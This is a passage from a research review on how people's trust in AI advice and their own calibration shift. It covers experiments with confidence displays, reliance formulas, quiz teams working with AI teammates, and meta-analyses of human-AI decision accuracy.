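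The bold judge does no better than someone who answers 50% every time, because the confident mistakes cancel out the benefit of being right more than half the time. The bold judge could become the cautious one by making every answer less extreme, without learning anything about cells, but would have to learn which cells are hard to become the selective one.

### A cautious AI and a near-certain one

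Participants first saw 40 labelled examples. They then judged 100 cells and learnt the correct answer after each one. For the next 100, they saw the AI's prediction after each judgement but not the correct answer. Finally, they judged 180 cells without seeing either. Their chance of winning a $4 bonus was 1 minus their Brier score on this last part, so the bold judge would have a 75% chance and the cautious one 79%.

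All participants used the same image classifier and knew it was right about 94% of the time, but each third saw its predictions in a different form.

- The cautious display showed the classifier's original probabilities. Its developers had trained it to predict the average probability that people gave to each image, so it expressed roughly human levels of doubt, far more than its own accuracy justified.
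- The near-certain display showed the same probabilities after the researchers had stretched them to match the classifier's accuracy. More than 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%.
- The label-only display said "blast" or "non-blast", with no probability.

The stretching never moved a prediction across 50%, so the AI's predictions were right and wrong for the same cells in all three displays. The table compares people's judgements in the first part, before they saw the AI, with those in the last part, after it was gone.

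| Display | Calibration error | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.063 → 0.041 | 0.058 → 0.068 | 70% → 74% |
| Near-certain | 0.062 → 0.068 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 69% → 72% |
| Label only | 0.067 → 0.067 | 0.047 → 0.052 | 67% → 70% |

Only the cautious display improved calibration. Its advantage was 0.021 over the label-only display (95% interval: 0.008 to 0.034) and 0.026 over the near-certain one (0.013 to 0.039). Expected calibration error also fell from 0.206 to 0.159 with the cautious display and hardly changed with the others. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts.

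These figures imply a final Brier score of about 0.22 for the people who had seen the cautious display and about 0.26 for the other two groups. So after 200 practice cells, those two groups still did about as well as if they had typed 50% every time.

People's answers were too extreme at the start, with almost half at most 10% or at least 90%. Hegeman and colleagues fitted the linear-in-log-odds model, which here estimates the actual chance of a blast from the probability people stated. On the average curve for the cautious group, cells that people rated 90% likely to be a blast were blasts about 68% of the time at first and about 76% by the end, so the group was still overconfident, but less than before.

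The failure of the label-only display fits earlier findings that outcome feedback does little for calibration, since labels that are right 94% of the time are nearly the same as outcome feedback. People learn from such feedback whether they were right about a particular cell, but they have to remember and add up many results to discover that the answers they gave with 90% confidence are right only 68% of the time. In *As Confidence Aligns*, feedback did limit the influence of the AI's confidence, but that is a different benefit from making people well calibrated.

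### General caution, or knowing which cells are hard?

The cautious display could have taught people which cells to be less sure about, since its probabilities were closer to 50% for some cells than for others. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because someone can learn to say 55% for a difficult cell and 95% for an easy one without either answer crossing 50%. Discrimination, a better test, rose by 0.010 in the cautious group, but this was not clearly more than in the label-only group (difference 0.006, 95% interval −0.003 to 0.014).

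Hegeman and colleagues therefore compared the whole distribution of judgements. They first replaced each stated probability with the fitted model's estimate of how often cells were blasts when that person gave that answer. If someone's 90% answers were blasts 70% of the time, they counted as 70%. The bold and cautious judges then become identical, because both get 70% or 30% on every cell. The selective judge still has a wider spread of probabilities, so any gain that remains after this step can't come from general caution.

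They then used a criterion from the statistician David Blackwell. One set of calibrated probabilities is more informative than another if it has the same average but is more spread out in a particular way. This guarantees that it supports decisions at least as good, however serious each kind of mistake is. The discrimination score is less strict, because two sets can have the same score even when one is better for a doctor who orders a further test at a 25% risk and the other is better for a doctor who waits until 50%.

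After this correction, people's judgements were only slightly more informative in the last part than in the first, and the gain looked about the same in all three groups. The people who saw only labels were not told which cells were uncertain, so the gain probably came from everyone's small improvement in accuracy. People therefore seem to have learnt mostly a general level of caution from the cautious display.

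The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and they compared the curves by eye, without a statistical test. People may still have learned a little about particular cells, since the interval for extra discrimination reaches 0.014, about a quarter of what the cautious group started with. More practice, or an AI that explained why a cell was hard to classify, might have taught them more.

### Do the two experiments agree?

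Both results fit the idea that people move towards the level of certainty the AI shows. In the income experiment, people's confidence mostly rose, away from their accuracy of 64%. In the cell experiment, the cautious display lowered confidence that had been far too high. An AI's calibration therefore doesn't determine whether it leaves people better calibrated. The well-calibrated AI in the income experiment probably did slight harm, while the badly calibrated one in the cell experiment helped.

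If people simply copied the AI's certainty, the near-certain display should have made them more extreme, but their calibration error rose by only 0.005, which is within the range of chance. They were already giving many extreme answers, so they may have had little room to become more extreme. The bonus also penalized confident mistakes heavily, and the instructions warned people about this.

People may also have been making inferences, not just imitating the AI. A novice who knows that an AI is right 94% of the time and sees it give a cell only a 65% chance of being a blast might reasonably conclude that they shouldn't be 95% sure themselves. If the AI reports 99% instead, the novice learns much less about how sure to be, because the AI is better at the task. This would explain why the cautious display lowered people's certainty while the near-certain one didn't raise it. An experiment could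 test this by telling some people that the cautious AI is no better than a novice. If people make inferences from the AI's confidence, the display should then lower their certainty less, whereas if they only imitate it, the effect should be much the same.

### Describing the AI or teaching the user

The display that taught people best was poorly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.036, compared with 0.005 for the near-certain display. This conflict between teaching people and describing the classifier accurately gets worse as AI improves, because a well-calibrated display has to become more certain as the AI makes fewer mistakes. A perfect classifier would show only 0% and 100%, which is the same as outcome feedback.

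A laboratory worker who relied on the cautious numbers for real decisions would recheck many predictions that were almost certainly right. Hegeman and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions with an AI whose stated confidence was more extreme than its accuracy justified, apparently because they trusted it more. So a developer might choose more extreme numbers to improve decisions made with the AI, but cautious ones to help users judge well later without it.

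They argue that this doesn't justify secretly misreporting how sure an AI is. The accurate probability should stay available, and a version meant for teaching should be clearly labeled. That seems right, but nobody has tested whether a cautious display still works when users know the caution is deliberate. If people learn partly by inference, as suggested above, the label could reduce what they learn.

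The cautious display helped on average because these novices were too extreme, but it would push the confidence of someone like Ana further below her real accuracy. A system could adjust its display to each user, but it would first need enough of that person's unaided answers to measure their calibration, often 100 or more according to Hegeman and colleagues.

### Chatbots, experts and longer delays

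Both experiments tested people without specialist training, in a single session, with a classifier that displayed one number or label. An experienced haematologist is probably less overconfident about blood cells than a novice, so the cautious display could make their calibration worse. The confidence of someone with years of feedback on their own judgement might also change less, since the running-count model of trust would predict that beliefs based on a long record are slow to shift.

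Chatbots usually give no numerical confidence, and in one experiment they had little effect on how accurately people later predicted their own test scores. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people in the UK practise ten fraction problems with or without a chat assistant. Everyone with an assistant could ask it for complete answers, and some also received feedback on how they were using it, or points for using it less. All participants then predicted their score on a test of six similar problems and took it alone.

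All five groups underestimated themselves on average. People who had practised without AI scored 0.93 problems more than they had predicted, and those with the plain assistant scored 0.53 more. Maier and colleagues found no significant difference across the five groups. Taken together, everyone who had an assistant scored 0.59 more than predicted, and the difference of 0.34 from the group without AI would be significant if it were the only comparison. Nobody planned that comparison, so it is only a hint that practising with AI made people slightly more optimistic. Their practice scores, which the assistant had raised, may have influenced them. Because everyone started out too pessimistic, the extra optimism would have made their predictions more accurate.

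Confidence in individual test answers also separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well in all groups. The average AUC was 0.75 without AI and 0.70 with the plain assistant, and the overall difference between groups was not significant. With only six problems, many people got all of them right or all of them wrong, so the AUC could be calculated for only 401 people.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had 211 American undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and writing an essay on it. Half of the laboratory sessions allowed AI, and about 70% of the students in those sessions used it. All students took a test without AI right after the session and another a week later.

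The students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher a week later, so part of the benefit remained when they worked without it.

At the end, Contractor and Reyes asked students how much access to AI had changed their scores, or would have changed them. As a group, students with access came close to the measured effect, while those without it overestimated the effect. But a group's estimate can be accurate even if many of its members are wrong, and it doesn't show how well students judge their own unaided answers.

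Neither experiment varied how sure the chatbot sounded. The effect could be stronger when people use a chatbot for months and it expresses certainty in words with every answer. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to chatbots that sound more or less sure, then checking people's unaided calibration several weeks after they stop.

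## When does misplaced trust make decisions less accurate?

Trust affects the accuracy of decisions only by changing how often, and when, people follow the AI. Suppose a person uses the AI's answer in a share r of cases and their own answer in the rest. The AI is right with probability a, and the person alone is right with probability h. If the person follows the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong, then

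expected accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × h

Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time and two people are each right 70% of the time on their own. The first person consistently relies on the AI in 60% of cases and gets 79% right. The second relies on it in 90% of cases half the time and in 30% the other half. They get 83.5% right in the trusting periods and 74.5% in the distrustful ones, which also averages 79%.

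These swings don't reduce accuracy in the formula because accuracy changes linearly with reliance (r), so only average reliance matters. That may be why the people who oscillated while working with a threat detector scored as well as others. Both people in the example would reach 85% accuracy if they always followed the AI. They score six percentage points lower because they rely on it too little, regardless of how steady their reliance is.

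### When swings help and when they hurt

The result changes if the AI's accuracy varies. Suppose it alternates between 95% and 55%, spending equal time at each, while the person alone is still right 70% of the time.

| Reliance on the AI | Accuracy while the AI is at 95% | Accuracy while the AI is at 55% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady at 60% | 85% | 61% | 73% |
| 90% when the AI is good, 30% when it is poor | 92.5% | 65.5% | 79% |
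| 30% when the AI is good, 90% when it is poor | 77.5% | 56.5% | 67% |
| 100% when the AI is good, none when it is poor | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

The same swings gain six points or lose six, depending on their timing. In general, if r̄ and ā are the averages of reliance and of the AI's accuracy, then

average accuracy = r̄ × ā + (1 − r̄) × h + cov(r, a)

The last term is the covariance, the average of (r − r̄) × (a − ā). In the example, reliance is always 0.3 away from its average and the AI's accuracy is always 0.2 away from its own. The covariance is therefore 0.06 (a gain) when they rise and fall together, −0.06 (a loss) when they move in opposite directions, and zero when they are unrelated. Bigger swings make the gain or loss bigger.

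People's reliance on an AI can fail to match its accuracy simply because they react late. This could happen if the AI's accuracy changes every 50 cases and a person's reliance follows after a delay.

| Delay | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| 10 cases | 76.6% |
| 25 cases | 73% |
| 40 cases | 69.4% |
| 50 cases | 67% |

With a delay of more than 25 cases, this person would do better to keep their reliance steady.

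People take longest to notice small changes in an AI's accuracy, but missing those changes also harms decisions least. If an AI's accuracy alternated between 80% and 70% every 50 cases, reacting 40 cases late would make decisions only 0.9 percentage points less accurate than steady reliance would. The delay in the phone-screen experiment by Tan and colleagues was about that long.

### What the formula leaves out

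The formula assumes that people can't tell good advice from bad. To allow for people who can, split the cases by who is right:

accuracy = both right + RAIR × only the AI right + RSR × only the person right

RAIR is again how often people correct a wrong first answer after right advice, and RSR is how often they keep a right one despite wrong advice. If the 85% AI and the 70% person make independent errors, both are right in 59.5% of cases, only the AI in 25.5% and only the person in 10.5%. Someone with a RAIR of 0.6 and an RSR of 0.4 switches to the AI's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, and gets the same 79% as before. With a RAIR of 0.8 and an RSR of 0.6, they get 86.2%, slightly more than the AI alone. Choosing the right answer whenever either of them had it would give 95.5%.

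If a person is no more likely to follow good advice than bad, the accuracy of their decisions with an AI always falls somewhere between their own and the AI's. The two can therefore do better together than either alone only if the person favors good advice at least somewhat, or if they reach answers that neither had at first.

Relying more on an AI can make decisions more accurate on average but also more harmful when some errors are worse than others. Suppose an AI makes 15 errors in 100 scans, missing ten tumours and raising five false alarms, while a doctor makes 30, missing four tumours and raising 26 false alarms. If a missed tumour does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the AI's errors do 105 units of harm and the doctor's do 66. Li and Steyvers also count every error equally in their main model, though they note that it could include unequal payoffs.

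Accuracy also doesn't measure the time people spend checking. Suppose an error costs $10, and a check that always catches it takes $1 of someone's time. Checking then pays only when the AI has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Before subtracting the $1, a check saves an average of 50 cents with the AI that is right 95% of the time and $4.50 with the one that is right 55% of the time. Someone who distrusts a good AI and checks everything may make very accurate decisions but waste money on most of the checks.

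Finally, h may depend on r. People who follow the AI for long periods might get out of practice or stop paying attention, which would make their own answers worse when they needed them. Swings could then change average accuracy even if the AI stayed the same.

### When the AI suddenly gets worse

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed five public datasets, including the chess data from Chong and colleagues, to see how well people perform when an AI's advice goes wrong. The table covers the half of the chess players whose AI got worse after 20 puzzles.

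| Puzzles | AI's accuracy | Players' final moves that were good |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 20 | good (80% over puzzles 1 to 20) | 69.6% |
| 21 to 25 | poor (20% over puzzles 21 to 30) | 20.8% |
| 26 to 30 | poor (20% over puzzles 21 to 30) | 32.8% |

Over the last ten puzzles, players averaged 27%, only slightly better than the 20% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. They adapted somewhat, improving by 12 points between the first five of these puzzles and the last five (95% interval 5 to 19). The accuracy of the moves players chose before seeing the AI's suggestion did not drop as sharply, so harder puzzles are unlikely to explain the fall in their final scores.

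Liu measures the damage as the share of earlier performance that remains, which here is the average of 20.8/69.6 and 32.8/69.6, or 0.385. But this measure also includes the loss of good advice, which no adjustment of trust could have prevented. A player who stopped listening as soon as the AI got worse would still have dropped from about 70% to whatever they could manage alone. To find out how much misplaced trust added to the damage, we need to compare people's answers to the same problems before and after they see bad advice.

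Two of the other datasets allow this. In one, 244 people without special training judged art. In the other, 223 people with an average of 15.5 years of experience in dermatology judged skin cases. Both groups made 24 judgements, and the AI was wrong on five of them.

| Measure | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Right before seeing wrong advice | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Right after seeing wrong advice | 34.0% | 43.9% |
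| RAIR | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 17 points in the art group and 7 in the dermatology group. The dermatology group lost less mainly because it ignored most advice, good or bad. When its participants were wrong and the AI was right, they corrected themselves only 10% of the time. RAIR and RSR add up to 0.97 in art and 0.95 in dermatology, close to the 1 expected if people followed right and wrong advice equally often. The simple formula therefore describes both groups quite well, with r at about a third in art and between 0.10 and 0.15 in dermatology.

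In the art data, people who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). The AI was right on 19 of the 24 judgements, so many of those who best resisted its bad advice probably lost more correct judgements when it was right than they gained when it was wrong. Testing people only on the AI's errors would make this group look like the most skilful users.

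A poor result after bad advice also isn't always caused by the advice. In a third dataset, 258 people planned trips of varying complexity. When the AI was wrong, final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across the conditions, but most of these differences were already present in people's first answers. The range alone therefore doesn't show that complicated tasks make people easier to mislead. On average, the bad advice lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, from 47.3% to 45.7%.

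### When the AI's confidence misleads

People who see how confident an AI is can adjust how much they rely on it from case to case, but this helps only if the confidence is informative. In an early test, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people decide whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the participant. Participants first judged ten practice photos without feedback, then 30 more, giving an answer before and after seeing the AI's.

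| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted | Gain in accuracy from first to final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches its accuracy) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points |

The overconfident AI led people to accept wrong advice more often, and the underconfident one led them to reject correct advice more often. Either way, they lost about 5 points of the possible gain. Fewer than 30% of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed that its confidence was off.

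The formula shows that these people were somewhat selective about which advice they followed. People without help were right on about 65% of such photos. If people couldn't tell good advice from bad, an AI that is right 70% of the time could raise their accuracy by at most 5 points. These people gained 12 points, so they were picking out good advice, using the AI's confidence, their own knowledge or both. With the miscalibrated AIs, people lost much of this benefit but still did at least as well as the AI alone.

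Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 126 people, but told them whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback on the practice photos. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised that it was miscalibrated. Participants with the overconfident AI accepted less wrong advice but rejected more right advice, and their accuracy gain of 8.0 points was not significantly higher than in the first experiment. They seem to have concluded from the AI's unreliable confidence that its answers were unreliable too, although it was still right 70% of the time. They needed to subtract ten points from its stated confidence and otherwise use its advice as before.

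A constant error in confidence like this one is easier to correct than poor discrimination. Li and Steyvers calculate how much discrimination matters for someone who makes the best possible use of the AI. Suppose the person is always 70% sure and right 70% of the time, and can choose between these two AIs:

| AI | Accuracy alone | AUC of its confidence | Best accuracy with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
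| More accurate | 80% | 0.6 | 80.2% |
| Better at flagging its errors | 75% | 0.9 | 85.3% |

A person's help barely improves on the first AI's accuracy, because its confidence seldom gives the person a good reason to overrule it. The second AI is less accurate alone, but people make more accurate decisions with it than with the first. Li and Steyvers also tested 110 people on a task with coloured dots, and found that they made better decisions when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. For someone whose own answers are no better than chance, though, only the AI's accuracy matters, because they should always follow the AI.

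Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested the effects of misleading confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. After answering each puzzle, participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. A pilot suggested that people alone would be right on about 26%.

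On eight puzzles, the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, which the researchers call "calibrated". On seven others, it was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, which they call "miscalibrated". People's accuracy rose by 20 points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

In this study, single answers count as calibrated or miscalibrated, but calibration can normally be judged only over many answers. If "high" confidence means 70%, an AI that is right on 70% of its high-confidence answers is perfectly calibrated, yet this study would count the other 30% as miscalibrated. The experiment tests whether confidence labels help people tell right advice from wrong. The puzzles also differed between the two sets and came in a fixed order, so some of the gap between 20 and 2 points could come from the puzzles or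 from how often the AI was right in each set.

The study's odds ratios give a clearer picture when converted into percentages, because they account for whether the person's first answer and the advice were right.

| AI's stated confidence | Wrong first answer corrected when the AI was right | Right first answer kept when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 68% |
| Medium | 41% | 93% |
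| Low | 14% | 88% |

People followed advice labeled high confidence and largely ignored advice labeled low confidence. On the "calibrated" puzzles, this gave them a RAIR of 0.65 and an RSR of 0.88, a sum of 1.53. On the other puzzles, the sum was only 0.82, so the labels led to worse choices than unselective reliance, which would give a sum of 1. Across all 20 puzzles, helpful and misleading labels were almost equally common. Someone who knew this would have ignored the labels, but participants got no feedback that would have let them find out.

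### Who gains most from AI?

In the formula, a person gains more from the AI when h is low, and more still if they know it is low, because they then rely on the AI more. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They showed 732 Americans 160 photos and asked how likely the person in each photo was to be over 21. They randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half of the photos. Everyone judged the other half alone, so the researchers could separately measure each participant's accuracy and average confidence.

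The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People with lower accuracy gained more, and so did people whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy. The table shows the fitted model's predicted gains for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure.

| Accuracy alone | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low | about 7 points | about 10 points |
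| High | about 3 points | about 5 points |

Nearly 80% of the participants were overconfident, and the average overconfidence across all participants was 10.6 points. More confident people did worse mainly on photos where the AI was right, presumably because they stuck to their own judgement, while less confident people did relatively badly on photos where it was wrong. Of those with access to the AI, 68% did worse than they would have by copying it every time. They had been told that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best, and too many of them may have thought they were among the best. The AI did better than about 94% of the people who worked alone.

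Caplin and colleagues found that the AI reduced the gap in accuracy between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles by 34%. They also estimated that the reduction would be 61% if everyone were perfectly calibrated. This estimate assumes that better calibration causes the larger gains, but they assigned only access to the AI at random, not calibration. People who judge themselves well may also be more careful, or better at understanding probabilities.

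Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found the same pattern among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, although the benefits were much smaller. The radiologists agreed with a panel of experts on 90.1% of findings without AI and 90.6% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, one standard deviation of better calibration was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 points, about as much as the average benefit. Less accurate radiologists again gained more. But the link with calibration was no longer significant when Martin measured it using expected calibration error, so it is less certain than the photo result.

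One experiment gives reason to doubt that poor self-assessment causes less accurate decisions. In the last of the datasets that Liu reanalysed, 249 people solved two sets of logic problems, and some took a tutorial in between. Among those who had misjudged their scores, the tutorial reduced the average error in their estimates from 1.67 problems to 1.14. But it made no clear difference to final accuracy when the AI was wrong (−1.4 points, 95% interval −8.9 to +6.0), though the interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit.

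The tutorial might not help, because people can know how often they are right overall without knowing which of their answers are wrong, like the hotel-review moderator. The measure in the photo experiment has the same limit, since it compares only average confidence with average accuracy. It seems better at identifying people who rely on the AI about the right amount than people who rely on it at the right times.

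### Quiz teams that mostly got it right

Some people choose well between their own answer and an AI's. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams. Before each round, every team picked two AI teammates from a pool of 16. On one type of question, players agreed on an answer, saw both AIs' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

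| Who answered | Right |
|---|---|
| Players before seeing the AIs' answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Players after seeing the AIs' answers | 81.7% |

The teams did much better than either the players or a typical AI alone. Players did not take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have corrected them, and switched to a wrong answer in 1.7% of the cases where they started with the right one. That is roughly 20 missed corrections and 10 harmful switches in 1,440 decisions, so under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, but both were rare. In 5.5% of cases, players reached the right answer even though neither they nor the AIs had it at first.

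These teams would score above 0.9 on both RAIR and RSR, far better than the people in the art and dermatology studies. One reason is that about half of the time they had no answer or were unsure of the one they had, and advice is easier to accept when you have no firm answer to give up. The question writers had also chosen topics where people and AIs have different strengths. The players were experts who could recognise a right answer, and they discussed each answer with teammates.

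When players chose an answer because an AI was more confident, they were right only 52% of the time. They used agreement between the AIs more often, but agreement can mislead. When one AI repeated a player's wrong answer, the player rejected the other AI's right answer 64.5% of the time. That figure must rest on few cases, because such mistakes were rare overall.

The other type of question tested timing. Anyone on either team, including the AIs, could buzz in and answer while the question was still being read, but a team that answered early and got it wrong lost five points and its chance to answer. Players could mute an AI, which stopped it from buzzing for the rest of the game. One team muted an AI immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the right answer was Christ.

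Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on, and together the eight gained 79% of the points that perfect muting would have earned. But only 9% of the decisions to mute came at the best moment. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%, and the early decisions were further off, by almost ten questions on average. Gor and colleagues also state that teams muted 3.4 questions too early on average, which can't be right if the other figures are, because the early decisions could make the average at most about 1.8 questions too early.

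Some delay in muting an AI was unavoidable. The researchers judged the teams against someone who knew in advance which questions each AI would get wrong, but real players have to see some mistakes before they have a reason to mute an AI. A team that muted each AI after its first error would often lose a useful AI.

### Results across many experiments

The quiz teams are unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The researchers call doing better than both *human–AI synergy*.

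A negative average means that someone who knew in advance whether the person or the AI was more accurate could have done better by using that one alone. It doesn't mean that AI made people's decisions worse. We would expect a negative average if people mostly can't tell good advice from bad, because their accuracy with the AI's advice would then fall between their accuracy alone and the AI's.

The results also depended heavily on which was better. Combining them helped when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and hurt when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team, which used the same type of participants and an AI with the same accuracy:

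| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The reviews result could come from people following the AI on a random 78% of reviews. They would be right on 73% of those and on 55% of the rest, which gives 69% overall. Following the AI at random, however often, would leave accuracy on the bird task between 73% and 81%, so it can't explain the bird result. People must have chosen well between their own answers and the AI's, or found the right answer after seeing both.

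A habit of sticking to one's own answer would also help explain the pattern. Someone who follows the AI in 30% of cases loses 70% of the difference in accuracy when the AI is better, but only 30% of it when they are better themselves. Even a slight ability to select good advice could then turn the smaller loss into a gain without cancelling the larger one. People's skill at selecting advice may therefore differ less between the two situations than the results suggest.

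The average may depend on which studies are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain in the studies from 2022 and 2023. But a larger analysis by the same group, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), again found a loss. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations across 1,955 results, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 across 171 results (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). The earlier analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI, so the move to generative AI doesn't seem to have removed the problem.

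Fewer than one in ten of the newer results reported how the AI performed alone. Results also varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task. The 2024 analysis found a loss when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and a possible gain when they created content such as text or images (g = 0.19, not significantly different from zero). Most experiments on trust and confidence involve fixed options, where losses are more common.

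People in these experiments also rarely had a chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reexamined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had conditions with outcome feedback. A typical study had one session of about 30 trials and no practice. The person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when there was no feedback (g = −0.17), and slightly better when there was (g = 0.12). The difference between these results was uncertain (95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69).

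The contrast was larger in studies where the AI explained its answers, where the figures were −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. Explanations may help only when people can learn which ones accompany right answers. But the studies with feedback may also have differed from the others in their tasks, their participants or how good the AI was. None of the 74 papers tested the effect of feedback directly by randomly giving it to some people and not others.

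## What helps people keep trust and self-confidence accurate?

A remedy can make decisions more accurate without making people better at judging advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed 67.8% of an AI's right advice with a simpler display and 77.4% with a richer one. But they overrode 43.8% of its wrong advice with the simpler display and only 35.4% with the richer one. The two rates add up to about 112% with the simpler display and 113% with the richer one, so the richer display made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when they should.

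The change still helped, because the AI was right 75% of the time. People responded correctly to 67% of its advice with the richer display and 62% with the simpler one. If they had accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice at the same rates, both figures would have been 56% with an AI that was right half the time. With an AI that was right a quarter of the time, the richer display would have lowered the figure from 50% to 46%. Raees and Papangelis therefore use a stricter standard, in which appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference.

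### Correcting self-confidence

In 2024, *Are You Really Sure?* tested three ways of improving people's calibration. Participants guessed people's incomes, as in *As Confidence Aligns*. In a second study, 241 people made 20 such guesses without an AI, using one of the three methods or none.

| Method | What people did | Calibration compared with no method | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think the opposite | Named facts that pointed to the other answer and the likeliest reason for being wrong, then rated their confidence | Better | More mental effort |
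| Betting | Bet up to 10 coins on each guess | No clear difference | Needs something to bet |
| Feedback | Made 20 extra guesses beforehand, learning after each whether they were right and whether their confidence fitted, then saw a summary | Better | More time, and cases with known answers |

All three methods also made the guesses more accurate. Betting may have failed to improve calibration because the largest possible bet was worth only five cents. People who used no method were the worst calibrated, yet they rated their own confidence as more appropriate than people in the feedback and think-the-opposite groups did. Asking people whether they are well calibrated is evidently a poor way to find out who needs help.

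The researchers tested only feedback with an AI, so the effect of the other two methods on reliance is unknown. In this third study, 117 people gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then decided. The AI was right on 15 of 20 cases. People who had received feedback beforehand were better calibrated and made fewer errors when the AI was right, which the researchers count as less under-reliance. But they were more accurate before they saw any advice (78%), so they had fewer mistakes for the AI to correct. When they disagreed with the AI, they ended up with the right answer no more often than people without feedback, and they made about as many errors when the AI was wrong.

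People who got feedback became better at the task, but there is no clear sign that they became better at choosing between their own answer and the AI's. Their improvement may have come from practice rather than feedback, because the other group didn't make the 20 extra guesses.

As a side effect, feedback also made people more likely to follow whichever answer had the higher confidence, their own or the AI's. They made fewer errors when the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, but more errors when it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The first two cases are more common when the AI is well calibrated, but if it is badly calibrated, the same training could do more harm than good.

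A later study, *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), found less benefit from feedback. In it, 159 people judged 20 income cases with similar feedback and learned whether they were overconfident, meaning their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by more than five points. They then judged 20 more cases without feedback. A third had no AI, a third saw an AI's advice after giving their own answer, and a third had an AI whose way of giving advice depended on how well calibrated they had been.

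| Group (53 people each) | Accuracy, first 20 cases | Accuracy, next 20 cases | Overconfident people, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62.3% | 60.4% | 42, then 44 |
| Advice after own answer | 62.9% | 70.3% | 49, then 25 |
| Tailored advice | 60.7% | 67.1% | 49, then 34 |

People who learned that they were overconfident and then worked alone showed no visible improvement. This doesn't quite contradict the earlier study, because Cau and Spano had no group without feedback. They compared cases judged during feedback with cases judged after it, so their starting figure would already include any improvement in the first few cases. The average calibration errors in their text also differ from those in their table, so the size of any change is uncertain.

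Calibration improved among people who saw advice after giving their own answer, but mostly because the advice changed their final answers and confidence. Their calibration error fell from 0.16 before the advice to 0.09 after it.

Cau and Spano conclude that these people agreed with the AI too readily. Among those who had been overconfident, final answers matched the AI's on 89% of the cases it got right and 86% of the cases it got wrong. Combining these figures with how often people switched, and how often they were right after a disagreement, suggests they were somewhat more selective than the similar match rates imply. When the AI was wrong, people had already made the same mistake about three-quarters of the time. When they disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in roughly 63% of cases where it was right and 45% where it was wrong. RAIR and RSR therefore add up to about 1.17, where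 1 would mean no selectivity. Nothing in the experiment shows that feedback made people selective.

Tailoring the advice brought no detectable benefit over the simpler system. Almost everyone was overconfident, and 46 of the 53 people received the same version. When the AI was confident, this version showed its answer immediately. Otherwise, it showed the AI's answer only after people had given their own.

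### Responding to very high or very low trust

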